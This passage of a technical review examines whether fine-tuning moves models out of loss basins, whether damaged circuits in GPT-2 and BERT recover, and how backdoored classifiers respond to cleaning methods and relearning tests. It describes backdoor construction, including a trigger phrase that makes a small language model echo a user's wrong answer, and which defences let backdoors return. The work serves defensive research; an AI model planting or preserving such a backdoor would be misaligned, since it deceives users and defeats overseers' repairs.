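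These barriers show that fine-tuning from one parent can lead to more than one basin. They don't show which models, if any, left BERT's basin, because there could be a straight path without a barrier from BERT to each group. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may make a small set of basins more likely without determining which one fine-tuning reaches. If so, two runs of the same repair procedure on the same corrupted model could end in different basins, and testing one run would not be enough.

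### Models fine-tuned for different tasks

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the siblings they tested shared one basin even when trained on different data, which might be expected to separate siblings more often. They fine-tuned models on photographs, clip art or sketches of the same 345 types of object. When they interpolated between models fine-tuned on different kinds of image, performance improved in the middle.

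Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, studied tasks that had less in common. They wanted to combine eight versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, each fine-tuned for a separate task. They plotted the loss for four of the tasks, which involved textures, satellite images, traffic signs and scenes. Each fine-tuned model was in a low-loss region, but there were "high-loss barriers between the per-task minima".

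Lu and colleagues nevertheless consider the plots consistent with their assumption that all eight models share a basin. If sharing a basin means that loss stays low along the straight line between models, that assumption is hard to reconcile with the barriers. The plots are not enough to determine whether the models share a basin in this sense, because Lu and colleagues give no barrier heights and the plots do not follow the lines between models. Each plot shows a flat slice through the average of the fine-tuned models, along the two directions in which they vary most, and eight models with millions of parameters will not generally lie in one such slice.

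They report that, for the version of CLIP in the plots, the fine-tuned models averaged 92.9% on their own tasks, while a model made by averaging all eight sets of weights reached 71.0%. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 76.0%. The averaged model had lost much of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added.

However, that loss does not prove that a barrier existed. The average contains only an eighth of each task's changes, and a model fine-tuned on traffic signs may be poor at satellite images anyway. If so, the loss on satellite images could rise steadily from the satellite-image model to the traffic-sign model, with no barrier between them.

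### What decides the outcome

The state of the parent seems to matter a great deal. Frankle and colleagues' copies separated when their parent had barely trained, and BERT may be an intermediate case. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer with a slightly different method. Its fine-tuned versions did not form clear clusters, and they handled the misleading sentence pairs much better. But the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models, so longer pretraining did not bring all the fine-tuned versions into one basin.

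The new output layer also contributes to the divergence, because it usually starts with random weights and its early errors can push the rest of the network in different directions. When Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model, the barriers shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Corrective fine-tuning often keeps the existing output layer, so a split might be less likely.

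**Learning rate.** A large enough step can carry a model over a ridge, as the one-weight landscape showed, and an extreme learning rate could wipe out what the parent had learned. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments, pretrained models generally did better at a learning rate of 0.02 than at 0.1, and fine-tuning on chest X-rays failed at 0.1. Their finding of a shared basin therefore applies to settings where fine-tuning works. A low learning rate doesn't guarantee a shared basin, since the duplicate-question classifiers split into clusters at 0.00002. That rate isn't directly comparable with the other two because the optimizers differ.

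Longer training can make a split between clusters of models more definite. Juneja and colleagues compared the duplicate-question models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a model from scratch on chest X-rays and found a small barrier between its best and final checkpoints. The fine-tuned model had no such barrier, although it had also trained long enough to overfit. Extra steps therefore seem to matter less when the starting weights are already well inside a basin.

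**Optimizer.** The optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, with Muon, a newer alternative. They trained GPT-2 models of about 30 and 50 million weights from scratch. AdamW produced weight matrices that acted much more strongly in a few directions than in the rest, while Muon's matrices acted more evenly across directions.

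Even after learned alignment, straight paths between models trained with the same optimizer had loss barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding a trained bend cut these to between 0.01 and 0.06. A similar bent path joined an AdamW model (loss 3.51) to a Muon model (loss 3.48), and the reported losses along it never exceeded 3.55. Such curved paths are weak evidence of a shared basin.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the choice of optimizer can have a larger effect than this. They constructed a problem for a network with two hidden units in which AdamW's and Muon's solutions lie in separate regions of zero loss. Every path between these regions, however curved, reaches a loss of at least 0.5. The proof concerns where the optimizers can settle under weight decay.

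Ordinary fine-tuning may be too short for weight decay to have much effect. With the settings for the duplicate-question models, weight decay removes at most 0.00002 × 0.01 of each weight per step. Three passes through 400,000 pairs in batches of 32 take 37,500 steps, over which weight decay shrinks the weights by less than 1%. But optimizers also differ in the direction of each step, so switching optimizers for a repair could still change where the model ends up.

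Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently. LoRA, a popular low-rank method, instead freezes each weight matrix W and learns a change BA, the product of two thinner matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 change has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which the model can move but not how far, so a low-rank update could in principle cross a barrier.

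The straight line from the parent to a model fine-tuned with a low-rank update BA is W + λBA, so the test scales the update from zero to full strength. To compare two models fine-tuned this way from the same parent, experimenters should interpolate the combined weights, because interpolating B and A separately can show a barrier between identical models. For example, if B and A are single numbers, one run might learn 1 and 1 and another −1 and −1. Both add 1 to the weight, but averaging the factors gives 0 and 0, which removes the update and returns the parent. None of the fine-tuning experiments described above used low-rank updates, so they do not show whether such updates stay in a basin more often.

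### Have these results been checked on large language models?

None of these experiments used a language model with a billion or more weights. BERT has about 110 million, and Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 models were smaller. Li and Shen measured barriers for Pythia-1B and OLMo-7B, but between independently trained models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning leaves the basin. A later section covers the regions around a large language model's weights in which it keeps its ability and safety.

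Extrapolating from the smaller models could err in either direction. In Lu and colleagues' tests, averaging lowered the largest CLIP model's accuracy by 15 points, from 94.3% to 79.1%. It lowered accuracy by 22 points in the version they plotted, which has about a third as many weights. Large language models have also trained on far more text than BERT, which may make them more likely to stay in their original basin. But RoBERTa still had barriers, and chat models go through several further rounds of training that these experiments did not include.

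A study of repair in a large model should therefore include its own baseline for the loss barrier that harmless fine-tuning produces. The experimenter could fine-tune several copies of the original model on harmless data, with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps as the repair, then measure the barrier between each copy and the original and between each pair of copies. A barrier between the original and restored models would mean little if harmless fine-tuning produced one just as high.

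## Does training on clean data bring back the original mechanisms?

Two models in the same basin can still do a task in different ways, so knowing which basin a restored model is in does not show whether it works as the original did. The experimental results differ depending on what the model learned first. A small language model that had learned a sound mechanism before it was damaged recovered most of that mechanism within a few passes through clean data. Image classifiers that had learned a fault from the start usually kept it after further training on clean images.

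### A circuit that re-formed in GPT-2

The evidence for recovery comes mainly from the name-completion experiments of Chhabra and colleagues on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. Earlier researchers had found that a small group of these heads, known as a circuit, is mainly responsible for completing "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". Some heads in the circuit detect that "Mark" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "Mark", and name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers partly counteract the name movers by lowering the correct name's score, and backup name movers take over if the main ones stop working.

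A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word. Chhabra and colleagues measured how far the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's, and this gap averaged 3.55 in the original model. The researchers who first described the circuit had already checked that it contained the right heads by replacing the outputs of components outside it with their average values. With only the circuit intact, 87% of the gap remained.

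Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on corrupted versions of 6,360 such sentences. One version ended each sentence with a random name not already in it, such as "Stephanie". After three passes, the name movers could no longer copy the right name because the S-inhibition heads steered them away from both names. Another version ended each sentence with the repeated name, "Mark". After five passes, the average gap had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, and the name movers copied the repeated name while the negative name movers suppressed it. A version that changed the second "Mark" to an unrelated name, such as "Tim", had no noticeable effect on the mechanism.

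Where the corruption worked, the damage was largely confined to the heads of the original circuit. Training on the corrupted data changed what those heads did rather than building a separate mechanism for wrong answers. Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the models on clean sentences, with three passes for those corrupted with random names and five for those corrupted with repeated names. In both cases, a circuit much like the original re-formed.

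The new circuits accounted for 95% and 96% of the restored models' performance, so the researchers had found the heads responsible for it. These percentages don't measure whether those heads match the original model's. The evidence for a match is that the same heads resumed the same roles. For example, head 9 in layer 9 was a name mover in the original model, lost that function during the corruption and copied the correct name again after retraining.

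Training on clean sentences strengthens the circuit even in an undamaged model. Three passes raised the original model's gap from 3.55 to 11.56, and about a fifth of the circuit's effect then came from heads that were new to it. For the same reason, the restored models had a stronger circuit than the original, with some extra heads. It is therefore fairer to compare them with an undamaged model given the same clean training.

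The study's other task allows that comparison. Given "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17", the model should continue with a later year. Chhabra and colleagues scored the model by subtracting the probability it gave to earlier years from the probability it gave to later ones. An undamaged model scored 95% after three passes of clean training. Training on impossible dates, such as a war from 1713 to 1712, lowered the score to −97%, and three passes of clean data then raised it to 94%. In their circuit diagrams, the undamaged model's circuit has 15 attention heads and the restored model's has 17, with 11 in common. Random selections of those sizes from 144 heads would share about two. The corruption had removed seven of the original 15 heads from the circuit, and four of them returned. The match is substantial but incomplete, though some of the difference may come from the automated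 circuit search, which depends on a cutoff for how much a head must matter to be included.

Chhabra and colleagues compared heads, circuits and outputs, but they measured neither the distances between models nor the loss along the lines between them, so their experiments do not show whether the models share a basin. The return of the same heads is indirect evidence that the corrupted model had kept much of the original's structure. Heads within a layer are interchangeable, so if the circuit had been built from scratch, nothing would have favored the old positions. The training was also fairly gentle. With ten sentences per batch, three passes take 1,908 steps. That is about a twentieth as many as the duplicate-question classifiers in the previous section took, and the learning rate was half theirs. So it is plausible that all three models share a basin.

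### Layers that had to start again

Recovery was less complete when the damage erased weights. In *Healing Powers of BERT*, Han, Zhang and Simion (2024) replaced the weights of whole layers with random values, then fine-tuned the damaged models on six text classification tasks and compared them with undamaged models fine-tuned on the same tasks. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for the 12-layer BERT-Base on four of the tasks. F1 combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

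| Task | Undamaged | Bottom half randomised | Top half randomised | All layers randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film-review extracts | 92.11 | 83.25 | 87.92 | 75.17 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 82.41 | 76.91 | 80.92 | 76.12 |
| News topics | 94.15 | 91.82 | 93.59 | 90.36 |
| Topics of financial tweets | 89.42 | 84.42 | 88.08 | 75.98 |

The last column shows how well a model does after fine-tuning when no layer keeps its earlier training. On the short extracts, an undamaged model did 16.94 points better than this fully randomised one. A model with its top half randomised kept 75% of this advantage, while a model with its bottom half randomised kept only 48%. On the full reviews, randomising the bottom half did almost as much harm as randomising every layer. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower layers, which capture basic features of language.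 Another likely reason is that randomising the lower layers gives the intact upper layers inputs unlike any they learned to process.

Exceptions included the larger version of BERT, which did slightly better at recognising emotions after its top quarter was randomised (93.38 instead of 92.39), and some runs that failed to train at all, with scores as low as 16.98. Han and colleagues reported the best result from any pass through the data, so a difference of a point or less means little.

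The damage to GPT-2 had redirected heads whose weights still held much of their earlier training, whereas BERT's randomised layers had lost theirs. GPT-2's corrective sentences also trained the ability that had been damaged. BERT's repair data covered one narrow task, but the lost layers had learned from a huge amount of general text, and training on that text again might have restored more. Han and colleagues also plotted the fine-tuned models' internal representations of news articles, and the topics overlapped more in the damaged models than in the undamaged one. Neither the plots nor the scores show whether the recovered models used their old mechanisms or new ones.

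### Classifiers that learned the fault first

The classifiers in Lubana and colleagues' experiments had no sound original mechanism to return to. The researchers added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to images from CIFAR-10, in a different position for each class of object. A network could learn this cue more easily than the objects themselves. In one version, 60% of the training images had the box. After training the classifiers on 47,500 images, the researchers tried to repair them with another 2,500 that had no box.

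They tested the resulting classifiers on images without the box, with the box in the right position, and with the box in a random position. In another test, they kept the box but swapped the picture for one of another class, and counted how often the classifier chose the class the box indicated. A sound classifier should score low on this last test.

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001 gave 75.8% accuracy on images without the box, but the classifier still relied on the box when it was present. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the box was in a random position, not far above the 10% that a classifier would get by always following the box. When the picture changed and the box stayed, the classifier followed the box 90.1% of the time. A learning rate of 0.01 helped only a little, raising accuracy with a random box to 23.6% and reducing how often the classifier followed the box after a picture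 swap to 83.4%.

The higher rate worked better on classifiers that had relied more heavily on the cue. When 90% of the original training images had the box, fine-tuning at 0.01 raised accuracy with a random box to 49.6%, while fine-tuning at 0.001 produced no such gain. A plausible explanation is that these classifiers had learned less about the objects, so fine-tuning had to change more of the network.

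Lubana and colleagues tested the connection with loss basins in longer runs of 100 passes through clean data. At small and medium learning rates, there was still no loss barrier on images with the box along the straight line between the fine-tuned classifier and the cue-trained one, and the two responded similarly when the box or the picture changed. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned classifier ignored the box. A barrier also appeared at every learning rate when all the original training images had contained the box. Those classifiers had learned to ignore the objects entirely, so they needed a new mechanism to classify clean images.

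However, with only 2,500 clean images, a large learning rate reduced the classifier's reliance on the box but often left it poor at recognising objects. Lubana and colleagues compare this to training from scratch, which reached only 47.5% accuracy on the same images.

### What a barrier can prove about mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanisms by how it responds to changes in its input. An intervention changes one attribute, such as the position of the box, and nothing else. A model is invariant to the intervention if randomizing that attribute does not raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions in a chosen set. A classifier that uses only the box and a classifier that uses only the object are therefore dissimilar, even if both label every ordinary test image correctly.

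The GPT-2 experiments used "mechanism" in a different sense. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A model that relearned the name-completion task with entirely different heads would have a new circuit, but it could still count as mechanistically similar to the original under the definition based on interventions. That definition also does not distinguish degrees of reliance, since a classifier that the box affects slightly and one that always follows it both fail to be invariant.

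Using this definition, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for reordered units and other symmetries of the network. The allowance for symmetries is essential. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports on 50 transformers trained on a number theory problem, each about 99% accurate. The models computed nearly equivalent functions, but without alignment all 1,225 pairs had a barrier, and accuracy on the line fell as low as 11% for one pair.

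The conjecture is hard to refute. If two apparently similar models have a barrier between them, the search may have missed the right alignment, or the models may differ under an intervention that nobody tried. The supporting evidence is mostly experimental, because the conjecture infers a difference in mechanism from a barrier, while Lubana and colleagues prove a case of the converse. They show that, for simplified networks with one hidden layer, models relying on attributes of unequal complexity cannot have a barrier-free line between them. The learning-rate experiments fit both the conjecture and its converse, but a large learning rate might also cause the barrier and the change of mechanism separately.

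The converse of the conjecture does not hold in general, because two models can use different mechanisms without a barrier between them. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each image, s from the object's shape and c from the cue, and outputs a·s + b·c, where a and b are weights. The correct output y is 1 or −1. On images with a reliable cue, s and c both equal y, so the squared error is (a + b − 1)². A model that uses only shape (a = 1, b = 0) and a model that uses only the cue (a = 0, b = 1) both have zero loss. The loss is also zero at every point on the line between them, since a + b = 1 there, so the two models share a basin on this data despite their different mechanisms.

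Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but expect them to be rare. They argue that a model trained in the ordinary way will usually learn both attributes when the two are equally simple, so two models that each use only one are unlikely to arise. But that argument is about models trained from scratch, and a repair may leave a mixture of old and new mechanisms.

A barrier can also be absent because the dataset leaves some weights free to change. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) describes how to find the directions in weight space along which they can change. For example, if no example in the dataset activates a certain feature, the weights that read only that feature can take any value. In the second and third layers of digit classifiers with three hidden layers, late in training, between 16% and 64% of each layer's dimensions were directions in which changing that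 layer alone had no effect, at least until the change was large enough to switch units on or off. Two models that differ only along such a direction could still respond differently to a cue that the dataset does not contain.

### A repair that forces the model out of its basin

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, training a model to put a barrier between itself and its starting point might remove the fault. Lubana and colleagues built a method on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which a later section revisits as a way to make models forget data. It minimises the sum

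total loss = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K) × L_invariance

where K is the number of classes. L_clean is the usual classification loss on the clean images, so it keeps the model accurate without the cue.

L_barrier = average over t of | 1 − L((1 − t)θ + tC) |

Here θ is the weights in training, C is the fixed weights of the cue-trained model, and L is the classification loss on images with the cue. The method draws t at random between 0 and 1, most often near the middle, and pushes the loss at that point on the line towards 1. Without this target, the loss could grow indefinitely.

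L_invariance = sum over classes of ‖ mean of r(x) for cued images − mean of r(x) for clean images ‖²

The vector r(x) contains the activity of the network's last hidden layer for image x. The invariance term makes the average activity for each class similar with and without the cue, so that the final layer receives little information about the cue. Training alternates between this term and the barrier term.

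The table shows the accuracy of classifiers whose original training data had the box in 60% of images. The last column shows the share of answers that followed the box.

| Repair | No box | Correct box | Random box | Swapped picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning at 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retraining a new final layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
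| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| The same without L_barrier | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| The same without L_invariance | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |
| Training from scratch on the clean images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

Connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated reliance on the box and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. But most of the improvement remained without the barrier term, so this dataset does not provide strong evidence that leaving the basin caused the improvement. The barrier term mattered much more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Lubana and colleagues gave each of those images a box whose colour and position together indicated the class. The classifiers followed the cue in 81.6% of swapped pictures without the barrier term, compared with 14.6% with the full method.

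The barrier term can also produce a new fault. In another dataset, each image included a picture of clothing as the cue. Without the invariance term, some repaired classifiers did far worse with a correct cue than with no cue. In one case, accuracy was 71.3% with no cue and 20.1% with a correct one. Lubana and colleagues explain that a classifier can raise the loss along the line by learning to avoid the class the cue indicates. A model can therefore leave the region where the fault was and still depend on the cue.

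The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not entirely equal, because the new method repairs the classifier using images with the cue, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only clean images. A useful control would be to fine-tune on images with the box in random positions, which would give the classifier direct evidence that the box is unreliable. The full method also failed in harder cases. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images had the cue, the repaired classifiers still followed it in 46% of swapped images.

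### Why the two lines of evidence are compatible

The clean data contradicted the fault in the GPT-2 experiments but not in the image experiments. Each corrupted sentence was identical to its clean version up to the final name, so training on any clean sentence penalised the wrong answer. The clean images lacked the box, so a rule about the box did not increase the loss on them.

In the classifier with output as + bc, clean images have c = 0, so the loss is (a − 1)² and its slope in the b direction is zero. Training from the cue-only model (a = 0, b = 1) therefore raises a to 1 and leaves b at 1. The resulting model is perfect on clean images, but when the cue points to the wrong class, the two terms cancel and the output is zero. If the repair images instead have a cue that is equally likely to point to either class, regardless of the true class, the average loss is (a − 1)² + b², and training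 leads to a = 1 and b = 0, a model that uses only shape.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides shortcut learning into encoding a misleading feature and losing useful features. Training on clean images without the misleading feature encourages a network to recover the useful ones, but puts little pressure on it to stop encoding the misleading one.

A fault can persist when the new data is consistent with it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined an attention head that responded to text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. Of 123 images on which the head had shown this behaviour, 121 still triggered it after full fine-tuning. The annotations were correlated with disease in the training data, so fine-tuning did not push the model to suppress the head. These X-rays contained the cue, unlike the clean images in the box experiments,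 but neither dataset contradicted it.

GPT-2 had learned to complete names during its long initial training and was corrupted only briefly, whereas the image classifiers had relied on the cue from the beginning. In both cases, moderate fine-tuning mostly reused what the models had learned earlier. This helped GPT-2, which had learned a sound circuit, but hurt the image classifiers, which had learned a shortcut.

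Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, offer further evidence that a sound starting point makes repair easier. They studied language models that had picked up shortcuts during fine-tuning, and split each change in the weights into directions ordered by strength. Discarding the weaker directions, without retraining, reduced the performance gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five on one dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The method needs the weights from before fine-tuning, so it cannot remove a shortcut that the model already had at that point. Sun and Troitskii consider their evidence preliminary.

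These experiments differed in both data and history, so they cannot show how much each contributed. One way to separate the two would be to train GPT-2 to give the wrong name only in sentences that contain a particular marker word, then retrain it on sentences without that word. The model would have worked correctly before the fault was trained in, but the corrective data would not contradict the fault. In sentences with the marker, the retrained model should still give wrong names if the data matters more, and correct names if the history matters more.

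### Why recovered accuracy settles neither case

Ranking the image repairs by accuracy on clean data would have put them in the wrong order. Fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate scored 1.7 points higher on clean images than connectivity-based fine-tuning, but left the classifier relying on the box. Only tests that changed the box or the picture separately revealed this reliance.

GPT-2 could still give correct answers after its circuit was seriously damaged. After three passes through the sentences with random names, the model still ranked "Mary" first as the completion of "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to". The logit for "Mary" was 21.70 and the logit for "Elizabeth", a name that does not appear in the sentence, was 21.40, which makes "Mary" only about 1.35 times as likely. A test that checked only the top answer would have marked the model correct, even though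 the name movers had stopped copying names properly. A restored model could in principle pass the same test with its circuit only partly repaired.

The BERT results show that a model can reach high accuracy even when almost none of its original mechanisms remain. With every layer randomised, BERT-Base scored 90.36 on news topics after fine-tuning, less than four points below the undamaged model. It learned most of what the test required from the task's own training data, so a similar score from a less damaged model would be weak evidence that its original mechanisms had returned.

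## Do models cleaned of a backdoor leave the backdoored model's basin?

A backdoor resembles the box in the previous section's images, except that an attacker picks both the cue and the answer it produces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A small language model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user wrongly suggests Quito. The attacker adds training examples in which the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. The finished model answers "Quito" when the question starts with that phrase and "Lima" otherwise. The usual fault measure is the attack success rate, here called backdoor success, the share of inputs with the cue that get the attacker's answer.

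A defender who suspects a backdoor usually has some clean data but doesn't know the trigger. The defender can fine-tune the model on the clean data or prune it by switching off the units that the backdoor seems to depend on. Some methods first try to reconstruct the trigger. Many of these repairs reduce the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, but on ordinary images the cleaned classifiers appear to stay in the backdoored model's basin, and most relearn the backdoor very quickly.

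### Cleaned classifiers that relearned the backdoor

Min and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They used ResNet-18 on all three datasets, and also ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images with one of four backdoors. BadNet puts a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, Blended mixes noise into the whole image, SSBA hides a different pattern in each image, and LC adds its trigger without changing any labels.

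Min and colleagues then tried five cleaning methods. ANP prunes units especially sensitive to small disturbances. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning on clean images. BTI reconstructs an approximate trigger, then fine-tunes on both clean images and correctly labeled images carrying that trigger. For comparison, they also cleaned the models with the true trigger, which a real defender would rarely have, by adding it to 10% of the fine-tuning images and keeping the correct labels.

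Min and colleagues gave each cleaned model a relearning test to see how much of the backdoor was left. On CIFAR-10, they trained the model for five passes through 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the backdoor. They kept the number low because ten BadNet images would have substantially raised backdoor success even in a classifier that had never had a backdoor. The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, averaged over the four backdoors. The last row shows a method they developed in response to these results.

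| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Backdoor success | Backdoor success after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 94.57 | 99.09 | |
| Never backdoored | 95.07 | 0.72 | 2.73 |
| ANP | 93.73 | 1.48 | 83.90 |
| I-BAU | 93.08 | 2.88 | 98.32 |
| FT-SAM | 93.07 | 3.02 | 87.26 |
| FST | 93.98 | 0.66 | 93.94 |
| BTI | 92.63 | 1.55 | 92.09 |
| True trigger, correct labels | 93.52 | 1.34 | 2.22 |
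| Path-aware minimization | 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 |

Across their settings, models cleaned with ANP regained about 82 percentage points of backdoor success on average, and those cleaned with FST about 85. Backdoor success right after cleaning did not reliably predict how much would return. FST had the lowest backdoor success of the cleaned models in the table, but only I-BAU did worse after relearning.

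The pattern had exceptions. When only 1% of the training images were poisoned, ANP's repair of the Blended backdoor held, and the backdoor's success rate was 0.82% after relearning. In ResNet-50, after I-BAU's repair of BadNet, relearning raised the backdoor's success rate only to 17.94%.

Cleaning with the true trigger was the only one of these first six repairs that consistently resisted relearning. After relearning, the repaired model's backdoor success rate was lower than that of the never-backdoored classifier for two of the four backdoors (4.93% against 8.12% for Blended, and 0.41% against 1.33% for LC). This is probably because the repair also trains the network to give the right answer when the trigger is present, which a classifier that has never seen the trigger has had no reason to learn.

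### Are the basins really separate?

Min and colleagues measured the backdoor error at points along the straight line between each backdoored model (t = 0) and its cleaned version (t = 1). Backdoor error is 1 minus backdoor success, so a high value is good for the defender. They report significant error barriers for every cleaning method and conclude that the backdoored and cleaned models are in different basins. The backdoor error stayed high all along the lines between the model cleaned with the true trigger and the other cleaned models, so they conclude that the cleaned models share a basin.

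The first conclusion doesn't follow from these curves. The backdoor error is near 0 in the backdoored model and near 1 in the cleaned one, so it has to rise somewhere in between. If the barrier is the rise above the worse endpoint, and the error there is 0.98, the barrier can't exceed 0.02, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Measuring the rise above the weighted average of the endpoints instead can give a much larger number, but that number mainly reflects how early the error rises. If the error jumped from 0 to 1 at t = 0.2, this barrier would be 0.8, and if it jumped at t = 0.5, the barrier would be 0.5. In neither case would a region of high error separate two regions of low error.

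The cleaned model has high loss by this measure, so saying that it has left the backdoored model's basin only restates the finding that backdoor success fell. Scoring the triggered images against their correct labels would invert the curve, but it would still run from one extreme to the other.

The evidence that cleaned models share a basin is also weak. A high backdoor error shows only that triggered images no longer get the attacker's label, and they may still get a wrong one. A classifier that guessed at random among ten classes would have a backdoor error of 0.9. The curve could therefore stay high even if the averaged networks could no longer classify images.

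Error on clean images is more informative because the backdoored and cleaned models both do well on them, so any barrier would appear as a rise in error between the two. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, Min and colleagues found almost no such rise along the straight line between the backdoored model and its cleaned versions. By this test, the cleaned models stayed in the backdoored model's basin, although loss can rise without changing the predicted labels, and error would not show that. The result agrees with the earlier finding that cue-trained classifiers stay connected to their starting point after fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates. These classifiers never had a clean original, so there is no original basin to look for.

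### Where the backdoor comes back

The curves are more useful for showing how far a cleaned model can move back towards the backdoored one before the backdoor returns. For the standard cleaning methods, backdoor success was above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. For the model cleaned with the true trigger, backdoor success was still no more than 2% at that point, and the backdoor error stayed high until over 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model.

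Two repairs can both reduce backdoor success to zero but differ in how easily retraining restores the backdoor. Suppose a network has a score for the attacker's label, and the backdoor works whenever the score is above zero. The score is 4 in the backdoored model, −4 after one repair and −16 after another. If the score changes evenly along the line from the backdoored model (t = 0) to each repaired model (t = 1), the backdoor stops working at t = 0.5 for the first repair and t = 0.2 for the second. Retraining that raises the score by 5 would restore the backdoor in the first model, at a score of 1, but not in the second, at −11.

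Every repaired model was judged to be in a separate basin from the backdoored model, including those that failed the relearning test. All the other cleaned models also supposedly shared a basin with the one that passed. However, the point where the backdoor reappeared did distinguish the repair that lasted from those that did not.

This point is still an imperfect measure because t is a fraction of the line's length, not a distance. A backdoor that reappears at t = 0.5 on a line of length 10 is 5 units from the cleaned model, while one that reappears at t = 0.2 on a line of length 4 is only 3.2 units away. Relearning also needn't follow the straight line, so there could be a shorter route back in another direction. Studies should report the line's length along with the curve.

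### Path-aware minimization

Min and colleagues used this observation to design path-aware minimization, a form of fine-tuning that makes the backdoor reappear later on the way back. It begins with a copy of the backdoored weights, W₀, and a mixture of clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all correctly labelled. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W back to W₀.
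2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction, to W′ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss at W′ on a batch from the mixture.
4. Return to W and apply that gradient there, so that the new weights are W − η∇L(W′), where η is the learning rate.

Ordinary fine-tuning slows down once the model handles the triggered images correctly, because the loss is then almost flat. At W′, which is nearer the backdoored model, the backdoor is stronger and the gradient is larger. In the example with a single score s, a standard loss for triggered images is log(1 + eˢ), whose slope is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = −4, the slope is 0.018. If the temporary step raises the score to −1, the slope becomes 0.269, about 15 times as large, so training continues to push the score down.

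As the table shows, average backdoor success was 2.24% after this repair and 4.55% after relearning. The repair lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered accuracy further, from 73.10% to 68.23%, and relearning raised backdoor success more, from 1.56% to 7.48%. SSBA had the highest success rate there after relearning, at 14.26%.

The step length ρ controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to relearning the backdoor. Against the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 gave 94.03% accuracy, but backdoor success rose to 33.29% after relearning. With a step of 0.5, the figures were 93.34% and 2.69%, and with 0.9 they were 91.99% and 0.30%. Min and colleagues used different steps for different backdoors in their main CIFAR-10 results, but a defender wouldn't normally know which backdoor a model has. They suggest choosing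 a step that keeps clean accuracy above a set threshold, such as 92%.

Another experiment suggests that the direction of the temporary step matters. Like path-aware minimization, FT-SAM calculates its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that most increases the loss rather than towards the backdoored model. When Min and colleagues combined FT-SAM with BTI's reconstructed triggers, backdoor success after relearning was 92–100% for all four backdoors. The reconstructed triggers and a general preference for flat regions therefore don't fully explain the benefit of path-aware minimization.

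### Earlier repairs along curved paths

The idea of using paths between models to remove backdoors is older. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, started with two backdoored classifiers, w₁ and w₂, and joined them by the curve

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

They trained only the bend, θ, on a small number of clean images, then used a model from the curve as the repaired model. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the model at t = 0.1 had 88% accuracy and 1.1% backdoor success, compared with 84% and 1.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 250 clean photographs of house numbers, both methods reached 89% accuracy, but backdoor success was 4.3% for the model from the curve and 63% after fine-tuning.

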